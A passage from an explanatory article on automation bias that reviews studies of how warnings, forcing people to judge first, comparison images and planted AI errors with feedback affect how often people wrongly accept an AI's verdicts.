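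The third experiment largely repeated the second and found that the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. Warned participants made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked without AI. After the researchers switched the AI off, the error rate was 15% for people who had been warned, 24% for those who had not and 6% for those who had never had AI. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning helped people avoid picking up the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did reliably worse than people who had never had AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably, so this evidence is weak.

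The second and third experiments did test reassuring verdicts. The AI's mistakes were false alarms for some participants and false reassurance for others. The type of mistake made no reliable difference to how often people followed the AI or how well the warning worked. But the participants were not doctors, and no real patient could be harmed by a missed disease. They also saw the AI's answer together with the sample, so the experiments can't show what a warning does when the AI confirms a judgement someone has already made.

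A general warning may be weak because it doesn't tell people which verdict to doubt. In the first experiment, participants who received no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates, but they still made the most errors on the samples the AI got wrong. Warnings can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people trusted a fair model less after a warning about bias.

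### Prompts that force reflection

Designers can also make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by showing it only on request or after a delay. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing functions, and asking people to judge first is one of them. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its advice did better than those who saw it first, but its advice still influenced both groups to some extent. Fogliato and colleagues note that such designs take extra time and can make people less willing to work with an AI.

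These results concern wrong advice in general. A delay would affect agreeing and reassuring verdicts equally, but having the AI answer only on request would not. A reviewer who was sure of her answer might never ask, so she would avoid false confirmation but also miss corrections. Accepting a verdict should also take as much extra effort as rejecting it. This wasn't the case for the data checkers who had to type in a correction only after rejecting a verdict.

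Another approach gives people something to compare the AI's answer with. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) asked 69 doctors to diagnose chest X-rays. For some X-rays, the doctors saw the AI's diagnosis alongside four images in which other doctors had confirmed that condition.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
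| AI's diagnosis with comparison images | 69% | 27% |
| AI's diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

The table shows how often the doctors were right. The comparison images may have helped slightly when the AI was right, though the margins of error are wide. The images made no difference when the AI was wrong. Solomon and colleagues say that the doctors trusted the AI too much. But the doctors did no better without AI on the X-rays it got wrong, so its wrong advice doesn't seem to have lowered their accuracy.

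The images all showed the condition that the AI had chosen, which may be why they didn't expose mistakes. A doctor looking for similarities could usually find some. Showing images of the most likely alternative would have been closer to asking doctors to consider the opposite. The study also didn't ask doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's, so we can't tell from it whether the images help when the AI confirms a doctor's mistake.

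### Planted errors with feedback

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they noticed them. A hospital or audit firm could similarly insert wrong AI verdicts among the real ones and tell reviewers which ones they missed. This would be most useful for reassuring verdicts, because reviewers usually learn about false alarms but rarely hear about problems that they and the AI both missed.

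In the screening example, 0.11% of the AI's clearances were wrong. Someone who reviewed 5,000 of them a year would see five or six real errors, and might never learn that they were errors. If her employer planted 50 false clearances, she would get feedback on all 50. If she caught 35, the employer could estimate that she catches 70% of such errors, give or take 13 percentage points.

Seeing an AI fail can make people check its output more. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated system that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen some wrong diagnoses in training later looked up more of the information needed to verify the system's advice, though still not all of it. This is stronger evidence of increased checking than a change in final answers would be, but the errors were wrong diagnoses of faults, not false reports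 that nothing was wrong.

Early failures had less consistent effects in other studies. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people followed an AI less after seeing it fail at the start, and warn that this could make them too reluctant to use it. Beck and colleagues' data checkers were unaffected by three wrong values at the start, but nobody told them the values were wrong. Feedback may explain the difference. Axt and To report that practice with feedback reduced favouritism towards attractive people and that training reduced confirmation bias in a new setting, but say it is unclear how well such gains carry over to other tasks.

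To test whether a reviewer notices when the AI wrongly confirms her view, planted errors have to match mistakes she makes herself. A hospital could take old scans that she misread and whose outcomes are now known, and return them to her months later. Some would come with an AI verdict that repeats her mistake, and the others would come without a verdict for comparison. If she corrected her mistakes less often on the scans with a verdict, the AI's agreement would be the likely cause.

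Planting false verdicts has drawbacks besides taking up reviewers' time. The hospital must remove every planted verdict before anyone acts on it, and frequent planting could teach reviewers to reject correct verdicts. They might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. The hospital would still need to recheck a random sample of real cases, because planted errors can't show how often the AI itself is wrong.
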